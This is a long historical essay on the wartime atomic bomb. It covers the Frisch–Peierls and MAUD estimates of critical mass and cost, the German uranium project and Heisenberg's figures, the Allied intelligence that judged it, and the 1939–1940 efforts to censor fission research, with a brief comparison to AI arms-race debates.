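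The Americans estimated that each kilogram of uranium-235 would do as much damage as about 30 tons of TNT, while the figures in the British report imply roughly 160. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on Compton's committee, had earlier argued that a nuclear bomb would do very little damage because most of its energy would go into heating the air. Peierls and other British physicists had worked out a reply to this argument. By November the committee, including Kistiakowsky, unanimously called for urgent development, although it relied on the more cautious estimate of the damage.

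This committee also wanted spending in stages. Before the government spent large sums, the committee said, engineers should build and test trial separators, and physicists should obtain samples of uranium-235 to measure. This work would cost millions of dollars. The plant itself might cost $50–100 million, and significant numbers of bombs might be available within three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

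Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. By spring, according to the Department of Energy, the project had plenty of money but too little time. The cautious order of work did not last. Popp and colleagues report that construction of the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge began in February 1943, six months before its first experimental unit started operating.

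### Mass or cost

The forecasts of 1941 did better on the amount of uranium than on the price.

| Source | Uranium-235 for a bomb | Cost of separation | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 25 lb (11 kg) | £5 million (about $20 million) | End of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2–100 kg | $50–100 million | Within three or four years |
| Outcome | About 70 kg of enriched uranium | About $1.2 billion | August 1945 |

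At the wartime rate of about four dollars to the pound, the British estimate comes to $20 million, and Oak Ridge cost about 60 times as much. The MAUD Committee had priced a single gaseous diffusion plant, but the Americans built three enrichment plants using different methods. Some of the extra cost came from building them quickly and from not knowing which method would work.

The comparison is still fairer than it first appears, because the output was similar. Oak Ridge produced a further 165 kilograms of enriched uranium between mid-August and the end of 1945, or a little over a kilogram a day. The British had quoted £5 million for that rate of production. Franz Simon, whose December 1940 study had put the cost at around £4 million, expected his plant to need 1,200 workers. The electromagnetic plant alone eventually had 4,800 people operating its vacuum tanks. Even allowing for the extra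 plants, the British had badly underestimated the industrial effort.

The committee would have underestimated the cost of its plant even if it had known the critical mass exactly, because it had priced the plant by daily output. A larger critical mass would have meant more separation for each bomb, and so fewer bombs from the same plant, but the cost of producing a kilogram a day would have been the same. If each bomb needed 70 kilograms, the plant could still have supplied about five a year, instead of three a month.

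The error about cost mattered more for Britain. By the summer of 1942, preliminary experiments had shown that the plants would have to be on a vast scale. According to H.M. Treasury's official account of August 1945, Britain could not build them without unacceptable interference with its other war production, and its factories were within range of German bombers. The US Army therefore took charge of building the full-scale plants in America, and the United States bore almost all of the cost. When the account came out, Britain was keen to present its part in the bomb in a good light, so it had little reason to invent this admission of weakness. Britain discovered its mistake before committing itself to a factory, which was the main benefit of holding back the large spending.

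The low cost estimate may also have helped the project survive its first year. A committee that asked for £300 million in July 1941, about what Oak Ridge cost, would have had much more trouble persuading a prime minister who was content with his existing explosives. Churchill later called the American spending a "heart-shaking risk", even with the research behind it. If the MAUD Committee had estimated the cost correctly, Britain might have stopped at research, and the committee's report might have been less persuasive in Washington. The underestimate helped people who wanted a bomb, but that does not make it a sound basis for the decision.

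The British date was also wrong, though less badly, at about twenty months too early. Compton's group was the slowest to see the importance of a uranium bomb, but its first report, which treated bombs as a distant prospect, gave a more accurate date of 1945. This was partly luck, since the forecast rested on a different idea of how a bomb would work.

### What the memorandum caused, and what the review caused

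The memorandum's clearest effect was the creation of the MAUD Committee. Thomson had been about to give up on uranium research, and within weeks he was leading a national inquiry into uranium-235. Oliphant also helped by vouching for the idea, as did Allier, whose news about heavy water made the German threat seem less hypothetical.

By March 1940, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, American research also indicated that concentrated uranium-235 could produce an enormous explosion, but checking this would have required a huge amount of money and organisation. This suggests that Frisch and Peierls added the argument that a bomb could be small. The British pursued that argument while the Americans put most of their effort into nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was already at war, which gave its scientists a stronger reason to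 look for weapons.

Nobody knows whether a correct figure would have been enough to start the committee. An estimate of 46 kilograms would still have been far less than the tonnes physicists had expected, and Oliphant's minimum reason for acting, to check that Germany was not ahead, did not require an estimate as low as a pound. But the larger figure would have made separation look much harder, because nobody had yet produced more than a trace of uranium-235.

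Frisch and Peierls's figure of a pound prompted the review, but no government committed large sums on the strength of it. Churchill, in his minute, and Roosevelt, in his instructions to Bush, acted on the MAUD Committee's figure of 25 lb and its plans for a plant. By the time Roosevelt sent his written approval, he also had Compton's range of 2 to 100 kilograms, and the United States was at war. In the autumn of 1941, James Chadwick told American visitors that pure uranium-235, if anyone could produce it, had a 99 per cent chance of exploding. His confidence depended on a year of measurements and calculations that Frisch and Peierls had not had in March 1940.

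## What Germany knew and did, and whether the urgency was justified

By February 1942 the German army had a better estimate of the critical mass than Frisch and Peierls had given the British government two years earlier. The army estimated in a report that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. That range contains the modern value and is slightly narrower than the 2 to 100 kilograms that Compton's committee had given the American government three months before. The United States had a bomb within four years, while Germany never began to build a plant for one.

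### A correct range and no programme

German scientists approached their government about uranium almost a year before Frisch and Peierls approached the British government. Popp and de Klerk (2023) recount in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that in April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, that fission might yield a powerful explosive. Army Ordnance took over the research shortly before the war, and its small nuclear section was the world's first military office of its kind. Frisch and Peierls knew none of this when they called a German project conceivable, but they had guessed correctly.

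Army Ordnance asked Heisenberg to set out the theory. In December 1939 he reported that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive vastly stronger than any existing one, and that the material would have to be almost pure. So the German army already had on file the link between uranium-235 and a bomb that Frisch and Peierls hoped to keep from Germany. But Heisenberg had not worked out how such a bomb would function. He pictured a reactor running out of control, and Popp and colleagues found no German work on what fast neutrons do in uranium-235, which was central to the British case.

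Little had changed by February 1942. According to *Why 3rd Reich produced no atomic bomb*, a translated talk about the project, the army's report contained some twenty lines by Heisenberg on a bomb and one paper from early 1940. The army planned to get a reactor working first and then develop it, perhaps to power ships. An explosive came last, and the army thought it too early to assess the prospects.

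The timing also hurt the German project. In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, Army Ordnance was ordered to concentrate on weapons that would be useful within about nine months, and it began handing the uranium project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and several generals met the scientists. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* records that Heisenberg was sceptical, and Speer concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war. He backed the V-2 rocket instead. Uranium research continued with fewer than a hundred people across 22 institutes and cost about 10 million marks over the whole war. At the 1940 exchange rate, the Manhattan Project cost about 500 times as much.

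The American and German governments had almost the same range for the critical mass but made opposite decisions, so the accuracy of the number cannot explain the difference. The Americans also had the MAUD report, which included a plant design, a cost, a date and an estimate of the damage a bomb would do. German officials had almost nothing besides the range. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme. Frisch and Peierls's number was much less accurate than the German one, but they had explained how a bomb would work, which physicists could check and officials could use to make a decision.

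Germany also had fewer resources for building a bomb. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, which generated about three times as much as Germany. A German plant of that size would have been an easy target for Allied bombers. Popp and colleagues therefore think Heisenberg was entirely correct that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war.

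The largest critical mass that would justify a bomb programme therefore differed between the two countries. A critical mass of 46 kilograms was small enough for the Americans but too large for the Germans, so the same range of estimates could support an American programme and rule out a German one. The memorandum's figure might even have harmed Germany. If German industry could have separated a pound of uranium-235 but not a hundredweight, a minister who believed a pound was enough would have paid for a plant that never produced a bomb.

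### Heisenberg's figures

It is doubtful that the German range was really an estimate. The report containing it was anonymous, and historians assume the figure came from Heisenberg, who gave several other figures. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* collects them.

| When | Who heard it | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1942 | Army Ordnance | 10–100 kg |
| June 1942 | Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who had asked how large a bomb would destroy a city like London | About the size of a pineapple |
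| Around 1942 | Manfred von Ardenne, the head of a private laboratory | A few kilograms |
| During the war | Otto Hahn | 50 kg |
| 6 August 1945 | Hahn and other captured scientists | Two tons |

The last figure comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists for six months in 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. Heisenberg gave the figure as his reason for doubting the news from Hiroshima. Hahn asked why he had previously said 50 kilograms, and Heisenberg answered evasively. Hahn and Ardenne reported their figures from memory, but the spread is too wide for faulty memory alone to explain.

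Hans Bethe suspected that Heisenberg had not wanted to know the answer. Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz, who went through Heisenberg's calculations of 1939 and 1940, found that he had stopped just short of working out a critical mass. They still believed that he knew roughly what it was and gave Hahn an outdated figure to hide knowledge he hoped to bargain with. Klaus Gottstein, who worked for two decades at the institute Heisenberg directed and had reason to think well of him, prefers the simpler explanation that Heisenberg had only ever made a rough guess and had forgotten it after three years of other work.

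Gottstein's explanation fits the evidence better. Heisenberg told a field marshal that the bomb was the size of a pineapple, which a man guarding a secret would not usually do. Eight days after Hiroshima, he gave the other internees a lecture on how the bomb worked. Gottstein calls its theory correct, while the historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), judges it an improvement that still fell short of an accurate estimate. Either way, Heisenberg made good progress in a week once he had a reason to, which suggests that he had not seriously tried before.

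The army's range was therefore right partly by luck. Compton's committee could explain why its own range was so wide and which measurement would narrow it, but nobody in Germany had done the work needed to do the same for the army's range.

### Did the German scientists try?

Historians agree that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb, but they disagree about whether its scientists tried to build one. In his first book on the subject, in 1989, Walker argued that the scientists had done their best to make a nuclear weapon, but that the state saw little need for one while it was winning the war and wanted quicker results once it was losing. Popp and colleagues report that his view in 2024 is much the same. He thinks the answer depends on what "try" means, because the scientists worked as hard as they could with the people and materials they had, but the state never set up a huge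 industrial programme.

Popp and colleagues sharply disagree with the second half of this. They argue that nobody in Germany ever started a bomb programme, so there was none to fail. The best evidence for their view is that no German physicist worked out the essentials of a bomb in five years. A shortage of resources cannot explain this, because Frisch and Peierls did it in a few days with no staff or equipment.

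There is also evidence that the Germans did not use the resources they had. In the spring of 1940 Harteck wanted to attempt a chain reaction and asked for all the uranium available. According to Popp and de Klerk, he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide, but he received 185 kilograms and the experiment failed. Germany later took some 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Belgium, and none of it went to the scientists. When Speer offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, Heisenberg declined because German physicists lacked experience with them. Walker's description fits the reactor research better, since the Germans carried out 22 reactor experiments during the war and improved their designs, but even there they probably did not work as hard as they could have.

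Popp and de Klerk went further in 2023, arguing that Heisenberg and Army Ordnance had both deliberately held the project back so that no visible success would tempt Nazi leaders to order a bomb. They pointed to a dozen oddities that all slowed the work and concluded that this could not be a coincidence. That inference is weak, because rivalry, caution and wartime shortages also slow research. The physicist Karl Wirtz, who took part, thought that Harteck might have gone short because a competitor wanted the experiment for himself. Popp and de Klerk concede that they cannot prove their theory, because none of Army Ordnance's internal papers survive.

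In 2023 Popp and de Klerk considered the German decision to use heavy water instead of graphite in reactors a dubious choice that cost two years. In 2026, writing with Reed, they called it correct, because new research had shown that German graphite really was too impure.

The scientists' own explanations are not much help. At Farm Hall, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, said the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied at once that he did not believe it, and the physicist Erich Bagge later called it absurd to say this of all of them. Heisenberg offered a more modest reason, that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. By then they were all captives of the Allies, and they would soon have to explain themselves to foreign colleagues and to other Germans.

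Neither account treats the missing memorandum as the only reason Germany had no bomb. Popp and colleagues themselves think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even with such a memorandum. They see a slim chance that it could have made a few bombs from plutonium, an artificial element that forms inside a reactor and does not require isotope separation, but only if it had begun a determined programme by about the middle of 1940. A German memorandum like Frisch and Peierls's could have made a difference in those months, but two years later it was probably too late.

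### The case for hurry in 1940

Nobody in Britain could have known any of this in March 1940, so it is fair to judge the demand for urgency by whether it followed from what Frisch and Peierls knew then, and by how much it depended on their wrong number.

The correct figure would have made the German threat look slower to develop and easier to detect, but it would also have lengthened Britain's own programme.

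Suppose Germany and Britain each need five years to get from the first research to a finished bomb, and Britain starts only when it discovers the German project. If it discovers the project after two years, it will finish two years behind. If both countries need eight years, Britain will still finish two years behind. As long as they work at the same speed, the gap depends on how long the German work stays hidden, not on how long a bomb takes to build.

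If a bomb needed only a pound of uranium-235, Britain could not have counted on discovering the German work. If it needed 46 kilograms, Germany could probably have hidden only the laboratory stage, but that stage could be long. British and American scientists did about three years of research before the US Army took over in August 1942. Britain could avoid falling behind during those years by starting its own research immediately, which cost very little, and could wait to build a factory until there were signs of a German one.

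The correct figure would therefore have supported urgent research nearly as well as the wrong one did, but it would have given much less support to Frisch and Peierls's other demand, that production begin as soon as possible. The British government started the research and delayed the factory, which is roughly what the correct figure would have justified.

The Allies might also have been able to attack a visible plant, which would have been cheaper than building a bomb. In Norway, Allied saboteurs blew up part of the factory that supplied Germany with heavy water. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* describes the raid as slowing the German project without ending it. A separation plant on the scale of Oak Ridge would have been harder to protect than a laboratory and much harder to replace.

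This reasoning assumes that a spy or a reconnaissance pilot would recognise the plant, and the American experience casts some doubt on that. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and one of its buildings at Oak Ridge was among the largest in the world, yet German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the project was. Britain could watch Germany more easily than Germany could watch Tennessee, but it could not count on a warning.

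Plutonium further weakened the argument for waiting. In the summer of 1940 German scientists learned from an American journal that a reactor would produce the new element, and Popp and de Klerk think that the plants for a few plutonium bombs need not have been conspicuous. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist working on the American project, warned that Germany might have six such bombs before the end of 1942. He was far too pessimistic, since Germany still had no working reactor in April 1945. But his fear was not based on the one-pound estimate, so a correct estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235 would not have removed it.

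Given what they knew, Frisch and Peierls were therefore justified in demanding urgent research. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which still had some of the world's best physicists. The evidence for a German bomb was thin, but it was enough to justify spending a few thousand pounds to guard against the danger of Hitler having one.

### What the Allies learned about Germany

Peierls had helped raise the alarm, and he was also one of the first to find evidence against it. Early in the war he went through German scientific journals to see who was still publishing, and on what. A large bomb project would have fully occupied many of the country's leading physicists, but Peierls found that most of them seemed to be carrying on as usual. He concluded that Germany had some atomic research, probably involving Heisenberg, but no crash programme.

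Klaus Fuchs did similar work. In a report that probably dates from late 1941, he examined a German paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes and judged it of little practical use, although he warned that it could be a "blind". In August 1942 he and Peierls surveyed about six months of German publications and found mostly minor matters. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war. Soviet scientists noticed the same pattern. Heisenberg edited a book on cosmic rays in 1943, while the American physicists most capable of building a bomb had stopped publishing.

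Journals could not settle the question, because a government can publish harmless papers to mislead its enemies. On 4 March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer wrote to a Manhattan Project security officer about uranium measurements by two of Heisenberg's co-workers, which a German journal had just printed. At face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that the ignorance it displayed might be deliberate or feigned. He was right to be careful about a single paper, but it is less likely that Germany had faked several hundred. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never surveyed the journals systematically.

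The sources disagree about when the Allies could be confident that there was no German bomb. The earliest date, the summer of 1942, comes from the popular website Military History Now. Its *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by then the British knew from a Norwegian informant that Germany's heavy water was going to only two addresses, and that they did not tell the Americans. Even if this is true, it showed only that the reactor experiments were small. Germany could have been separating uranium isotopes elsewhere without heavy water.

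The evidence for 1943 is better. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the British scientists' knowledge to that summer and adds that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. Niels Bohr, who escaped from Denmark that autumn, wrote that intelligence reports had by then made it quite clear that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended. He wrote this more than a decade later, in an unsent draft letter to Heisenberg, and may have remembered the reports as more certain than they were.

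American intelligence reached the same conclusion in 1944, according to a dissertation by Houghton. The US Army had sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to investigate, and by that November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had determined that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

The Manhattan Project was still growing after British scientists had largely stopped worrying about Germany. Oak Ridge was under construction in the summer of 1943, and the project's workforce peaked in the middle of 1944. The Americans did not necessarily ignore good evidence, since they may never have received it in a convincing form. But fear of a German bomb, which had justified a few university experiments in 1940, was now part of the case for one of the largest industrial projects in the world, and nobody seems to have demanded stronger evidence of the threat as the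 cost rose.

### Rotblat and the momentum of the project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Liverpool, had joined the project because of Germany. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he doubted from the beginning whether his presence there was justified. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a "shortcut". In late 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned.

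The fear of a German shortcut to the bomb is easy to understand, and the possibility is very hard to rule out. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a pound of uranium had looked like a shortcut when most physicists were thinking in tonnes. But someone who treats every conceivable shortcut as a reason to continue will never have enough evidence to stop, so Rotblat deserves credit for setting himself a limit.

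Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) relates that security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy, and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the truth is more complicated than the usual story, in which Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Wellerstein also notes that the story apparently became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985.

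The CERN Courier observes that few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Rotblat's silence may have contributed to this, but anyone could see how the war in Europe was going. People who had worked on the bomb for years wanted to find out whether it would work, and the war against Japan gave them another reason to finish it.

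That reason may have existed much earlier. IEER's *Always the Target* presents what it calls fragmentary evidence that senior planners already assumed a Japanese target in May 1943. The scientists were still worrying about Heisenberg then. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, drawing on Wellerstein's work, describes a gradual change from a weapon meant to deter Germany to one for striking Japan first. If so, the German threat still motivated many of the scientists after it had stopped guiding the people in charge.

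Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had become so expensive and complex that stopping was out of the question. This describes well how officials felt, but it justifies their decision poorly, because a plant is worth finishing only if the result is worth the remaining cost, however much has already been spent. The war with Japan could have been a reason to continue, as could the MAUD Committee's earlier argument that no country would want to be without the bomb after the war. Officials would have needed to defend either reason on its own merits, because Frisch and Peierls had asked for a counter-threat to Germany.

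Britain and the United States had both planned to proceed in stages, but their stages tested whether a bomb was possible. Neither the MAUD Committee nor Compton's group proposed a point at which the government would reassess the German threat and cut back if it had passed. Stages like these let a government stop a project that proves unworkable, but they do not prompt it to reconsider a workable project that has lost its original purpose.

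### Was the race a mistake?

In debates about AI, some people cite the atomic race as a warning. They fear that governments or companies will rush to build dangerous systems because they wrongly believe a rival is about to do so. On this view, the scientists who pressed for the bomb made the same mistake. They believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942, so there was no German bomb to race or deter. On the same view, the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by as much as a decade. Without the pressure of the war, the United States might not have paid for such a programme, and if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the chances of controlling it by international agreement might have been better.

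Walker's history supports part of this argument. He finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without the German project and credible reports of its existence, and he concludes that without them there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. The later steps are much more speculative. Fission was public knowledge, and several countries had physicists who understood it. The world of the mid-1950s would have had its own wars and rivalries, so nobody can say with confidence that it would have been safer if the bomb had first appeared then.

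The argument also includes the concession that the scientists were arguably right to support the project given what they knew. When Roosevelt approved research in October 1941, Speer's meeting with Heisenberg was still eight months away. A good spy might have reported how small the German project was, but even perfect intelligence could not have revealed whether it would stay small, because Germany had not yet decided.

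The argument's practical advice is to join a race only when highly confident that a rival is racing. This is sensible for a large industrial programme, and better information about Germany in 1942 and 1943 would have been very useful. For early research, the standard is too strict. A country that waited for such confidence would lose time for as long as its rival's laboratories stayed hidden, and it might never catch up if the rival succeeded.

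The criticism is most convincing for the last two years of the war, when the Allies had good evidence about Germany and kept expanding the programme anyway. By then the scientists who had started it had little control over it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped alert Roosevelt to the danger of a German bomb in 1939, circulated a petition in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender. He and some 70 other scientists asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself, but the petition never reached him.

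## What secrecy protected and what it cost

Frisch and Peierls wanted to keep German scientists from asking whether separated uranium could make a bomb, more than from learning a particular number. They feared that a rumour linking separated uranium with a bomb might set a German scientist, in their words, "thinking along the right lines". Peierls later listed what such a scientist would have to ask: how readily pure uranium-235 splits, how large the critical size would be, how powerful the explosion would be, how much industrial effort the separation would take, and whether the military value was worth it. He believed that any competent physicist who asked would reach similar answers. If so, there was little point in guarding the figure of one pound, because a rival could work out his own figure, and perhaps a better one. The question was worth guarding, but it could be stated in one sentence,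 and no government could stop a foreign physicist from thinking of it unprompted.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov sent his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations for a chain reaction with fast neutrons and a sketch of an experimental bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov apparently knew nothing of the British work.

The German army, too, had the connection on file before Frisch and Peierls wrote, but nobody in Germany pursued the other questions. British secrecy did not cause this lack of curiosity, but it kept Germany from learning the best reason to overcome it, which was that able physicists in Britain had found an encouraging answer and their government was acting on it.

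Wartime secrecy came to cover three things: how a bomb works and how to make the material for it, the existence of a programme, and the evidence that led officials to believe their country needed a bomb. Governments hid all three together, but the case for hiding each was different.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

The bomb had no single secret. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, lists nine discoveries that led to it. Physicists had published five of these by the spring of 1939, though Leo Szilard tried to stop them from publishing.

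He had worried about this since before anyone knew of fission. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he began to look for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

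Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so he thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down. Szilard was more concerned about the consequences of being wrong, so he thought it was more cautious to assume that the chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

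On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group he believed was working on the same problem. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, and he promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said that he was studying fission but did not mention secrecy. The French now knew that they had a competitor. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

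The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French article arrived, he saw nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

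The plan then came close to working. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr joined, although he doubted both that a bomb was possible and that the secret would hold. Merle Tuve's laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and on 7 April Joliot sent his next results to *Nature*.

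In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of August 1945, Henry DeWolf Smyth attributes the refusal to a single American paper sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart, drawing on Joliot's papers and his colleagues' recollections, gives a fuller and more convincing explanation. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group wanted to develop nuclear power and feared losing funding if others published first. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already made the group's discovery. Joliot's group could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. They might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They also expected copies of any private papers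 to reach Germany.

Weart adds that the French thought a bomb was unlikely to be built for many years, if ever. That may be so, but Popp and colleagues note that Joliot and his two closest collaborators applied for a patent on an atomic explosive in May 1939, which suggests they saw some value in the idea.

On 22 April, *Nature* published Joliot's results, which gave three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look only barely possible, but the French overestimate convinced many physicists that it was a real prospect. George Paget Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the army. Like the memorandum's estimate a year later, the published French figure was too optimistic, and it helped start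 official uranium research in both countries.

Weart calls the failure of Szilard's secrecy effort disastrous. Joliot's article certainly helped Germany to start early, but it also alarmed Thomson, who would chair the MAUD Committee. If Joliot had not published it, Britain might have started later too.

### Why censorship worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals still published fission research. Szilard withheld a paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, because they had not yet made their names. The U.S. government's uranium committee would not act, and at its April 1940 meeting an admiral suggested that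 the scientists censor themselves.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged the censorship of fission research in American journals. He argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, which Smyth dates to April and Weart to about the beginning of June, and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. He mailed the papers to a few colleagues, who approved the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within weeks American journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission. The scheme had no legal force, and Smyth congratulates the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation".

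Authors whose papers were withheld could still get credit for them later. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, and the *Physical Review* did so. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the journal's editor drew up in March 1946. Two of them, received in early 1941 and published in April 1946, reported the discovery of plutonium. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

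Protecting credit cannot be the whole explanation, because Szilard's plan of 1939 had also let authors register their claims with a journal. The war made more difference. When Breit wrote his letters, German troops were pursuing the beaten French army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley replied that six months earlier he would have opposed such a scheme. Breit also needed fewer people to agree. In 1939 one laboratory in Paris had been able to wreck the agreement, but by the time Breit wrote, the British and French were already silent, so he had to persuade only American editors. An author who held back a paper could also see that his American rivals were under the same rule.

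### What Germany learned anyway

In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard an article predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed an important letter by McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. According to Weart, they had failed to see that their result was relevant to fission. This is a weakness of voluntary censorship, because a scientist can withhold a dangerous result only if he recognises the danger, and explaining the danger to every scientist would spread the secret.

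Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit, but German physicists had read the letter. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been thinking of using element 93, now called neptunium, in a bomb. He learned from the letter that it soon decays into element 94, plutonium, which lasts far longer. Popp and colleagues think that anyone who knew Bohr and Wheeler's theory of fission could have inferred the rest, so holding back Turner's article gave little further protection. In August 1941 another German physicist, Fritz Houtermans, outlined a reactor for producing the new element.

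The worst leak of 1940 reached the German readers whom the censors feared, but they made almost no use of it. The German army's report of February 1942 praised element 94 in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical part, which drew on 140 secret reports, described no work on the subject. The Allies were lucky, and Breit was still right to want such papers held back, but not every paper he stopped would necessarily have helped Germany.

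The best-known claim for the benefits of secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, then asked him to keep it secret, and he did. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured German graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons and advised against using it. Germany relied instead on heavy water and never had enough. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

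Later research has undermined most of this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements and finds that Bothe's graphite contained more absorbing impurities than any that Fermi tested. Bothe's figure for it was about a fifth too high because he, like the Americans, used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. He was still right that German graphite was unsuitable. The Americans got better graphite mainly because they found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke of every kind and had lost its American imports in January 1940. Fermi's secret figure was close to the modern value partly by luck. Park and colleagues attribute the match to errors in the experiment, and when the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, their result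 was less accurate.

Opinion on Bothe has shifted quickly. Reed still called his measurement mistaken in *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020), but in 2026 he co-authored Popp's article, which goes too far in calling it "absolutely correct". Bothe was right about the graphite he had, but he attributed more of its neutron absorption to the carbon than to the impurities, and his figure for pure carbon was more than twice the modern one. If he had been able to read Fermi's result, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample.

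But within months Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, had found the impurities without Fermi's help. The army acknowledged them in February 1942 and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. An American article might have led Germany to the impurities sooner, but it could not have supplied the raw material. Pegram's request was sensible in 1940, when nobody knew any of this and it meant delaying only one paper, but it probably was not decisive.

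### Silence as a clue

Censoring a method can reveal that a programme exists. The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts that in 1942 Flerov searched foreign journals for articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

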